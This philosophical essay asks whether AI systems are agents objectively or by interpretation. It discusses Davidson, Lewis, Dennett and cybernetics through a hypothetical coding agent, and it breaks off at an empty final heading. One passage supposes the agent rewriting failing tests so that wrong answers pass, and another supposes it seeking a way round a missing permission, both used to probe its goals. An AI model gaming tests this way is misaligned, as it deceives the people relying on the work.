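# Is agency an objective property of AI systems or a matter of interpretation?

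## What is in dispute when people ask whether an AI system is an agent

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. People have it and stones do not, and most who study the subject think dogs have it too. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can have it, partly because they disagree about what makes something an agent. Some hold that it depends on what goes on inside the system or how its parts work together. Others hold that a system is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to make sense of what it does.

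Suppose a programmer asks a language-model agent to find out why a company's accounting software crashes at the end of every month. Such an agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text, run commands on a computer. The program reads the code, makes a change, runs the tests, gets a list of failures, and makes another change. After five hours, it delivers a version that passes. One observer who has followed the log says that the program wanted to finish the job, since it kept finding ways around whatever stopped it. Another says that it wanted nothing and only computed outputs.

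These two observers may agree about every line of the log, and they would probably make the same guess about what the program will do if one more test fails. The first observer can also accept that the program computed outputs, so they disagree about whether that is all it did. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) reject one common argument that it is, which infers that language models only predict text from the fact that developers first train them to do so. They call this the redescription fallacy. The task that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system can do afterwards, and developers go on to train these models for other things as well. Rejecting this argument does not show that the program wants anything.

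Published work supports both observers. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), language models have no beliefs or feelings, and users who assume otherwise are making a natural human mistake. Millière and Buckner report an opposing argument from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that people reliably recognize acts such as answering a question, including in language models. Because answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, they argue, anyone justified in saying that a model answered is also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. The strength of this argument depends on how reliable our everyday practice of recognizing such acts is, and people developed that practice by dealing with one another.

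### The word "agent"

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that changes something else, as acid changes metal. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which roughly means acting for a reason. The account goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In Davidson's early version, a reason is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, a woman turns on the light because she wants to read and believes that the switch will help. If the light also alerts a burglar, alerting him is still her action, though she did not intend it, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally.

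The standard theory also requires that the desire and the belief cause the movement in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. The desire caused the movement and fits it, but he did not let go on purpose. For the accounting program, then, the theory requires internal states that function as a desire for the tests to pass and a belief that a certain edit will make them pass, and the program must make the edit because those states function that way. A line in the log that reads "I want to fix this" does not show that the program has such states.

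Some philosophers require still more. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, start from Anscombe's view that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it and the person acting can answer without observing herself. They argue that giving reasons takes place between conscious beings who recognize one another as such, and that AI systems cannot take part. If every kind of agency required this, most animals would not be agents either.

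Computer scientists use the word "agent" far more broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes AI as the study of "agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions" (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*), where a percept is anything that comes in through a sensor or an input channel. The definition in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) covers any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, while other engineers require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps. By the minimal definition, the accounting program is clearly an agent, and so is a chatbot that answers questions about train times. A vendor who calls a system an agent in this sense therefore does not contradict a philosopher who denies that it is one in Davidson's sense.

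Other researchers assess agency by several dimensions or capacities instead of answering yes or no. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) use a list of seven capacities, including representation, learning and forming expectations. Such profiles make systems easier to compare, but they don't settle the dispute, because one can still ask whether a system's score on each dimension is a fact about the system or about the people scoring it.

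### Five cases

A rock rolls down a hill because gravity pulls it and nothing is in the way. No part of it registers where it is, and a wall across its path stops it. Nearly everyone wants a theory of agency to exclude the rock, but its path alone is not enough to rule it out. Chai and Railton point out that a grain of sand adrift in a current may move much as a living thing does, and that the difference lies in how the movement comes about.

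A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches the heating on or off accordingly. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer. A person chose the set value, and the device can control only the heating.

A bacterium has no nervous system, but it moves away from harmful chemicals and toward nutrients. It also constantly rebuilds its own body from what it takes in, and it dies when that stops.

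The other two cases are neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical weight. The weights and the wiring determine the network's output for a given input. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network does at its task. Training produces a policy, a rule by which inputs and history determine outputs or their probabilities.

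AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself. Once engineers stop training a network of this kind and freeze its weights, it always gives the same move probabilities for the same board position. It will still answer a surprising move with a strong reply, but it no longer learns from its games, so it can lose the same game repeatedly.

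The last case is the language-model agent with its accounting task. A language model is a network first trained to predict how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next, given the tokens before it. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers teaches it to follow instructions. Engineers then run it in a loop with tools, a memory and a task. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Entropy-Based Understanding Assessment* (2026) formally defines the result as a quadruple (M, S, A, π), where M is the language model, S the internal state, A the set of available actions and π the policy that selects an action given the state. In the accounting case, S includes the code that the program has read and the tests that have failed, and A includes editing files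 and running commands. The weights in M can stay frozen throughout the task while S changes with every result.

### Three meanings of "objective"

In their call for papers for *AI Agents* (2026), a special issue of the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne ask whether people who apply the word "agency" to new systems are tracking a mind-independent fact, negotiating a useful terminology, or creating a legal or social fiction. People use the word "objective" with much the same range of meanings.

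A bacterium would have a membrane even if nobody had ever been around to notice it. If agency is objective in this sense, the accounting program either has it or lacks it, however people find it convenient to describe the program, and the whole profession could be wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating these systems as human, concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems genuinely possess the forms of agency that people attribute to them. The word "genuinely" adds something only if possessing agency differs from fitting the description of an agent.

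Some facts hold only relative to a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at a hundred kilometers an hour relative to the ground. Both are matters of fact, and someone who measures her speed relative to the ground and says "fifty" is wrong. Agency may be relative in the same way, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues. If we draw the boundary of an AI accounting program around its frozen weights, the system is a function that never changes. If we draw it around the loop, the memory and the tools, the system bases each step on the result of the last.

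Agency might also be a matter of agreed usage. A limited company is a person in law because legislatures and courts treat it as one. That rule may be wise or foolish, but examining the company could not show that it is mistaken. Cappelen and Hawthorne suggest that in ethics, product design and law, people are not just discovering whether AI systems are agents but "actively settling it".

The first observer could mean any of three things by insisting that the accounting program is *really* an agent. If she means a fact independent of every observer, "really" contrasts with "seemingly", and a discovery about how the program works could refute her. If she means a fact relative to a description, her claim is as incomplete as "really moving" until she says where the boundary lies and what counts as a goal, after which others can check it. If agency is only a matter of agreed usage, "really" means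 "by the rules we now have", and an opponent who dislikes the result should argue for different rules rather than run experiments. Two people can therefore argue about whether the program is an agent without noticing that they mean different things.

Most people who stress interpretation do not think agency is just a matter of agreed usage. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and whether that works in a given case is not up to the predictor. Dung, who follows Dennett on simple goals, holds that they are objective patterns of behavior that one can discern by taking this stance. List treats the success of such explanations as an indicator of agency rather than its definition, just as a driving license indicates that someone can drive but is not what the ability consists in. Given the same evidence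 about the accounting program, List and Dennett could expect the same behavior from it. But List allows that a system could be easy to predict as an agent without being one, which Dennett's definition rules out.

### The positions, and what hangs on the answer

Realists about agency hold that a system's mechanism, causal structure or organization determines whether it is an agent. Interpretivists hold that the best interpretation of a system's behavior determines what beliefs, desires and goals it has. Each camp includes more than one position, and other positions fall between the two.

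- For Dennett, anything that one can usefully and extensively predict from the intentional stance is a system with beliefs and desires.
- Feedback accounts ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences.
- Representational accounts require internal states that stand for the goal and cause the action, a view that *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor and contrasts with Dennett's.
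- Biological accounts require an individual that keeps itself in existence.
- For those who think that agency depends on a frame of description, there is no verdict until someone has chosen one.
- Deflationists suspect that "agent" is a convenient metaphor, which interface design and marketing may have helped along, as *Is the `Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) suggests.

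No ranking of the five cases from least to most agent-like would satisfy all of these people. Davidson thought that having beliefs and desires requires competence in a language, which rules out the bacterium but leaves the language-model agent as a candidate. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose biological account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, count the bacterium as a minimal agent and exclude artificial systems because they do not maintain themselves through metabolism.

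For prediction, the least demanding reading may be enough. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, uses the intentional stance as a method and sets aside questions about sentience. Someone deciding how closely to supervise the accounting program needs to know whether it will look for another route when it lacks a permission, and can ask this without a theory of desire. Still, it matters whether the pattern will last. There is reason to expect the same persistence in unfamiliar conditions if something inside the program keeps it working toward its goal, but not if its behavior has matched an agent's only by accident so far.

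Responsibility is often thought to require free will, for which List gives three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and control over the resulting action. Agency would then be necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. List notes that judges treat a premeditated crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker. The law can also decide to hold a system or its operator liable, as it did with companies, before philosophers settle whether the system is an agent. Such a decision moves blame and cost from some people to others, which is a reason to be careful about saying "the AI did it".

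Agreeing on how to use the word "agent" seems least adequate for settling moral standing, since it would be odd if a committee could give a system interests, or take them away, by redefining a word. Dung asks whether agency contributes to moral status, but calls his discussion speculative. His account of agency also deliberately avoids presupposing consciousness, so a high score on it would not show that a system can suffer. Minimal agency can hardly be enough for moral standing anyway, because on the biological account every bacterium has it, and few people think it is wrong to kill bacteria with an antibiotic.

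## Dennett's intentional stance and the claim that agents are real patterns

Interpretivists have to explain what makes one interpretation of a system's behavior better than another. Donald Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis both approached this by imagining an interpreter who starts out knowing nothing about her subject's language, beliefs or desires and has to work them all out together. Philosophers call this task radical interpretation.

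### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson's interpreter has only behavior as evidence. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a man says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. Davidson lets the interpreter assume that the man holds this sentence true, but she still doesn't know what it means. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that she can't know what he means without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what he means.

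Davidson breaks the circle with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the man is rational and that he mostly believes what she would believe in his place. He can see that it is raining, so he presumably believes that it is raining, and "Es regnet" probably means "It is raining." She then checks her guess on other days. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, stresses that for Davidson the principle is not optional. If nobody could make sense of a creature's noises and movements by assuming that it was rational, there would be no reason to think it had strange beliefs rather than no beliefs.

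Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives his interpreter far more information. She knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl thinks, not how anyone could find out, and he proposes six principles as an answer.

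Two of these matter most for agency. Charity requires the interpreter to ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires that he ought to have given his life so far, including any mistakes that we would have made with the same evidence. The Rationalization Principle requires those beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what his body does. Lewis wants to state this in terms of decision theory: of everything Karl could do at a given moment, what he actually does should have the highest expected utility. In the usual notation, the expected utility of an action a is

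EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is how likely Karl thinks outcome o is if he does a, and U(o) is how much he wants it.

Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work. Perhaps he thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent, and getting wet is worth −10 to him and carrying an umbrella −2. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × (−10) = −6, so taking it is better. But he might think the chance is 30 percent and hate getting wet twice as much, which also gives 0.3 × (−20) = −6. Both interpretations make his choice rational, so we can't decide between them by rationalization alone. If he has just heard a forecast of 60 percent from a source he has reason to trust, charity is a reason to prefer the first.

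The interpreter knows everything about Karl's brain, but none of the six principles requires her to look for a belief there. In Lewis's preferred method, she first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behavior and the evidence he has encountered, treating his speech as just more behavior.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Daniel Dennett applied the same approach to machines and animals. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move.

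She could take the physical stance, which means finding out the state of every component and using the laws of nature to work out how the computer will reply to her last move. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly use the physical stance on computers when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that one won't start because it is full of flood water.

From the design stance, she would ignore the components and predict the behavior from the program's instructions. Her prediction would be right as long as nothing breaks. We do the same with an alarm clock when we expect it to ring at the set time, whether a spring or a battery drives it.

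Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to take the intentional stance. She would work out the best move, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to play it.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks this third strategy into steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
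2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule, these beliefs are the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people the list starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

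So the computer will leave your knight alone because it knows that it would lose a rook by taking the knight, and it doesn't want to lose the rook. The strategy rarely singles out one move. But in most positions only about half a dozen of the many legal moves make sense, and knowing that the computer will choose one of those helps a great deal.

Each stance is riskier than the last because it requires more assumptions. Someone using the design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and someone using the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. The intentional stance also presupposes intelligence, which a psychologist would want to explain. Dennett compares an intentional explanation to a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by describing machinery that produces the behavior without a little man inside who already understands everything.

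In 1971, Dennett avoided saying that the computer really had beliefs. He defined an intentional system as one whose behavior we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calling the beliefs "belief-analogues" instead would not change the predictions. Ten years later, he no longer left open whether such a system really has beliefs.

### Objective, but visible only from the stance

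Dennett claims in *True Believers* that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behavior. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" and holds that although we choose whether to adopt the strategy, we don't decide whether it succeeds. On his account, we can discern a system's beliefs only by adopting the strategy, and confirm them only by seeing how well it works.

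The obvious objection to Dennett's view is that it makes everything a believer. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the belief and desire to match, so they gave us no predictive power we didn't have before.

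The thermostat does a little better, since Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But hardly anything about the device ties these beliefs to heat. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until it is hard to think of anything its states could be about except the heat in this room.

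Dennett finds no "magic moment" on this path at which the device starts to represent the world. His test mentions only behavior, but it indirectly requires a complicated interior, because a system can't get far along the path without one. Ned Block disputed this with an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table.

Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Perhaps we need the intentional strategy only because we can't predict people's behavior from physics. Suppose that Martians of vastly superior intelligence could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing share prices days in advance, without attributing desires to anyone. They would have no more need to treat us as believers than engineers have to treat thermostats that way. If we count as believers only for observers who can't do the calculations, whether we have beliefs seems to depend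 on the observer.

Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real pattern. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have dialed with his other hand, or a colleague could have placed the order in a different voice, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The pattern they miss is that each of these physical events is a way of ordering 500 shares.

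Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. They hear a woman answer the phone and say that the caller is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after working out, among many other things, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human knew nothing about the junction, so her success looks like magic to the Martian.

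It is unclear how much this proves. A Martian who can calculate anything can also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand, so he would get no event wrong, actual or possible. But he lacks a way of grouping the events. A realist could say that grouping events conveniently is not the same as discovering a property they have. Dennett needs a reason to think that some groupings exist in the world whether or not we make them, and he offered one in 1991.

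### Bar codes and gliders

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) begins with six printed images, which he calls frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on in each row, which produces five black bars. It also added random noise, from 1 percent in frame D to 50 percent in frame F. The bars are plainly visible in D but can't be seen in F, although the same program printed both.

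Dennett uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to decide whether a pattern is really there. One can always transmit a frame in 900 bits by sending one bit (a 0 or a 1) for each dot. If there is a shorter description that reproduces the frame exactly, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", the frame contains a real pattern; if not, the frame is random. The description has to belong to a system that could describe any frame, since otherwise one could name the frame "F" and send a single letter.

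Suppose that noise turns black dots white and white dots black, and that 50 bits are enough to state the rule for the bars and the number of exceptions. Frame D has 9 exceptions. Stating the position of one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, because 9 bits can distinguish 512 positions and 10 bits can distinguish 1,024. So describing D takes 50 + 9 × 10 = 140 bits instead of 900.

The same method fails for frame B, which has 90 exceptions and would need 950 bits. But there is a cheaper one. Sender and receiver can number all the possible ways of choosing 90 dots out of 900, and the sender can then transmit just the number of the right choice. The length of that message is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices, which comes to about 418 bits. With this method the frames compare as follows:

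| Frame | Exceptions | Bits to say which dots | Total, with 50 bits for the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 9 (1%) | 70 | 120 |
| B | 90 (10%) | 418 | 468 |
| A and C | 225 (25%) | 725 | 775 |
| E | 297 (33%) | 818 | 868 |
| F | 450 (50%) | 895 | 945 |

In E, mentioning the bars still saves 32 bits. In F, mentioning them only makes the message longer, so by this test F does not contain the pattern, even though the program was written to print it. Dennett asks only whether a shorter description exists, and frame B shows why this matters. Someone who knew only the first method would have wrongly concluded that B had no pattern.

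A description often doesn't need to capture every dot. "Bars with 25 percent noise" takes about 50 bits and fits both A and C, though it reproduces neither. Suppose Jones bets on the dots in frame E by assuming perfect bars. He will be right about two times in three. Brown has found some order in the noise, and after much harder work he is right nineteen times in twenty. Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones is making money too, and perhaps more of it, because he has time to place more bets. Scientists also give up accuracy for brevity when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. By contrast, nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers claim to see in human affairs.

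His next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell has eight neighbors. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. These rules are the whole physics of this world. Nothing in it moves, since cells only switch on and off where they are.

In Conway's Game of Life, a group of five cells called a glider returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. Someone who recognizes a glider can predict that in 400 ticks it will be 100 cells down and 100 cells across, without applying the game's rule to a single cell. She runs a small risk of being wrong, because stray live cells might destroy the glider on the way.

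In principle one could build a complete computer out of gliders and similar parts. Dennett quotes an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for one that could also copy itself, which would need a screen three kilometers across. If the computer were playing chess, an observer who realized this could predict what the dots would do by working out White's best move, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. This shows better than the Martian example that intentional patterns aren't just a stopgap for unknown physics, because anyone can learn all the physics of the Game of Life in a minute and still have the chess left to discover.

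### How real is a mild realist's belief?

Dennett calls his position mild realism and compares beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity has a definite position, and you can be wrong about where it is, even though you won't find it by cutting the object open. Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard, by which beliefs are real only if a matching pattern in people's brains, made up of sentences in an inner language, produces the pattern we see in their behavior, much as a rule in a program produced the bars in the frames.

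Dennett answers with another set of images, which he made from a blurry scatter of dots that was denser in five places. He repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random on the image and gave all three dots the color that most of them already had. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although no rule for bars had produced them. So a clear pattern in what a system does is weak evidence of a matching pattern inside it. In 1981 Dennett had expected some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis to turn out to be true of brains, and denied only that it had to be.

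Dennett holds that a belief can be a cause even if no single item in the brain corresponds to it. In his view, if changing one thing reliably changes another, the first is a cause of the second. If a restaurant in New York and another in Tokyo put the same "Free Lunch" sign in their windows, predicting the size of each crowd requires knowing how many passersby will read the sign and believe it, while the color of the lettering matters much less.

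His view is harder to defend when two patterns fit equally well. In another of his examples, Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman named Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and over the years they predict her behavior equally well, though each makes mistakes that the other avoids. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can dismiss his mistake as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If their records are equally good in the long run, and neither can improve his predictions by studying the mistakes, Dennett accepts that no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true account of Ella's beliefs, and that the choice between them is up to the observer.

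Some interpretations are still plainly wrong. Suppose Jones has to say that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. If he then has to invent a reason for that mistake, his interpretation is failing.

Davidson thought that indeterminacy was harmless and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, if a woman calls emeralds blue, an interpreter can say either that she means green by "blue" or that she means blue and is mistaken about emeralds, as long as the interpreter is consistent. But switching temperature scales never changes a prediction about whether the pond will freeze tonight, whereas Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live. Dennett is right that this indeterminacy is more serious than Davidson's comparison allows.

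Lewis conceded less. He accepted that interpretations can tie when none satisfies all the principles, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but he refused to believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly. A proof that they could, he wrote, would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Ella's case does not refute him, because both interpretations of her get some things wrong. But it suggests that two imperfect interpretations can differ more than the example of the thief would lead one to expect.

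Suppose two engineers disagree about the accounting program. One says that it wants the software to work, and the other says that it only wants the tests to pass. So far both have predicted every edit. This is not yet a case of indeterminacy, because they can still compare their interpretations by giving the program permission to change the tests. If it regularly rewrites a failing test so that a wrong answer counts as right, that is evidence against the first engineer's interpretation. But suppose it does this only occasionally, and neither interpretation predicts its behavior better overall. Dennett would say that there is no fact about which of the two goals it has. It could still be a fact that the program has goals and that deleting the company's accounts is not one of them.

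Realists object that Dennett has given up realism. They argue that if it depends on the observer's taste whether Ella wanted to die, then her wanting to die is not a fact about Ella, and calling both patterns real doesn't help. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system instantiates the pattern well, a short program can compute the interpretation. An interpretation that needs a special clause for every state does badly on this test because it takes a long program to compute.

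Dennett gave a partial reply in *True Believers*, where he argued that when and why there is no fact of the matter is itself an objective fact. Nobody decided that two interpretations of Ella would work equally well. This reply supports the claim that Ella is an agent, which Brown and Jones both accept, better than it supports any claim about what she wanted. Dennett declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism or instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only useful devices for prediction.

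In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross extend the idea of real patterns to everything that exists, including the objects of physics as well as beliefs. On their test, a real pattern must do more than compress data. It must also support predictions beyond the data already in hand, from some physically possible point of view, whether or not anyone occupies it, and carry information that one could not otherwise track. If they are right, goals can't be dismissed as "only" patterns, because everything else is a pattern too. But this result depends on a very contentious view of physics, and it doesn't settle what Ella wanted, since two rival patterns could both pass the test.

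### What the view says of the five cases

Attributing desires to a rock, as with the lectern, doesn't help us predict what it will do. We can say that the rock wants to get to the bottom of the hill, but anyone who can see the slope already knows where it will go. The line between agents and other objects is not perfectly sharp, though. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths, and thinking of it this way helped the electrician protect a water pump. Dennett concedes that the intentional stance works a little even for lightning.

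Dennett treats the thermostat as about the most rudimentary intentional system that could interest anyone. A bacterium has a better claim to be one, because it is a product of natural selection. Dennett argues that where natural selection has operated, we can expect creatures to respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to assume they are well designed. He applies the strategy to animals as simple as clams. On this view, a bacterium would have a few very simple beliefs and desires, even without a nervous system.

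The game-playing network with frozen weights is close to Dennett's original example. His test doesn't require a system to learn. An opponent can predict that AlphaZero will punish a blunder in a position no one has seen before, without knowing any of its weights. But to predict whether it will avoid a line that has already beaten it, as a sensible human player would, she does better to switch to the design stance, because it no longer learns. Its goals are also limited to the board, and Dennett called the rationality of the chess computers of 1971 "pinched and artificial" for a similar reason.

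Whether the accounting program is an agent depends on how much one can predict by supposing that it wants the tests to pass. To find out, someone could take away a permission, rename the files or move the program to another machine, and see whether it still gets the tests to pass. If the supposition keeps predicting its behavior across many such changes, the program is an agent by this standard, and an observer who says that it only computed outputs is describing the same events from the design stance. If a slight rewording of the instructions is enough to make it pursue something else, it may want things in little more than the sense that the lectern did. Researchers have since used Bayesian methods to compare the stances, by asking which one makes the observed behavior more probable, and have begun to apply the stances to language models.

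## Agency as feedback and adaptation to changed consequences

An engineer might take away one of the accounting program's permissions to see whether it still gets the tests to pass, and use its persistence as evidence for an interpretation. Other theorists think that having a goal consists in the persistence itself. In their view, a system has a goal if it corrects its course whenever something pushes it off, or if it would act differently if its actions stopped having their current effects. These are facts about cause and effect that would hold even if nobody had ever tried to predict the system.

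### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led them to write an essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve. Teleology had a poor reputation in science, chiefly because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. Yet biologists have never found it easy to do without purposes, and the prevailing view is still that they can't, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996).

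Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, look at an object only from the outside, by comparing what goes in with what comes out. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behavior, and then divide behavior into ever narrower classes:

- Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone.
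- Active behavior is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Otherwise it is random.
- Purposeful behavior is teleological if signals from the goal keep correcting it along the way.
- Teleological behavior may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

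Engineers call these correcting signals negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo turns left when the ship is to its left, and stops turning when the ship is straight ahead. The gap between the torpedo's heading and the ship's position controls its steering, and the steering reduces the gap. Feedback can fail when a machine overshoots and then overcorrects, so that its swings grow until it misses the target. The three authors noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. This similarity led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

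Their classification applies to both machines and living things, but it does not count every machine as purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can just as well fire it at random.

The essay supports both views of whether purposes are objective. It defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may" be interpreted as directed to a goal, a definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues admit is vague. But they also insist that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to take a drink selects the drink, not a sequence of muscle contractions. Feedback gave them a more exact basis for treating purpose as objective, since whether signals from the ship steer the torpedo doesn't depend on the observer.

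They were less clear about how much feedback a purpose needs. They write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require feedback, yet they class a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behavior without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two statements by distinguishing signals that start a movement from signals that steer it. A signal from the frog starts the strike, but signals continue to steer a movement after it starts only in teleological behavior.

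### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) applies these definitions literally. He points out that if behavior is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move, as a lamppost would when traffic passes. He also notes that "correlation" is never defined, so it presumably has its ordinary meaning of a mutual relationship between two things, which is a very weak requirement for a goal. A firework supplies its own energy, and if it burns out on a roof, it has ended up in a definite relation to the roof, so the definition gives us no reason to deny that the roof was its goal.

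Taylor also doubted that we can identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Every successful torpedo run ends with both a hole in a ship and the destruction of the torpedo. We call the first the torpedo's goal, probably because we know what the navy wanted.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their essay. They also changed their classification to allow for passive behavior with a purpose, Nahas reports, and gave as examples the movement of a compass needle and of a weighted roulette wheel. Seven years earlier, they had used a roulette wheel as their example of a device designed for purposelessness.

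This concession made their position harder to defend. A compass needle pushed aside swings back toward north, which from the outside looks just like correcting an error. A rock at the bottom of a valley also rolls back after a push. Anyone who defines feedback by inputs and outputs alone, as the 1943 essay does, will have trouble explaining why the torpedo has a purpose and the rock doesn't.

### Searching for something that does not exist

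According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, an object can attain a goal only if it receives some signals from the goal at some time. Suppose the accounting program spends an hour looking for a bug that crashes the software, when the real cause is a faulty memory chip in the server. The bug doesn't exist, so it can't send signals, yet the program searches exactly as it would if the bug existed. The same is true of an explorer looking for a city that never existed. If these searches have a purpose, it can't consist in being guided by the thing sought.

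One solution is to treat the goal as a setting rather than an object. *The Things We Do* uses the example of a car's cruise control. The driver presses a button at 65 miles an hour, and that speed becomes the system's goal. The goal doesn't have to send signals, because the system measures the car's actual speed and compares it with the stored one. Similarly, the accounting program could get its signals from the failing tests, and its goal would be for them to pass, even if they never do.

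This handles many cases, but it stores the goal inside the system, where an observer of inputs and outputs can't see it. The 1943 essay had deliberately left out internal structure. Those who wanted to keep to the outside view instead identified the goal of a search by what the searcher would have done in other circumstances.

### What would have happened otherwise

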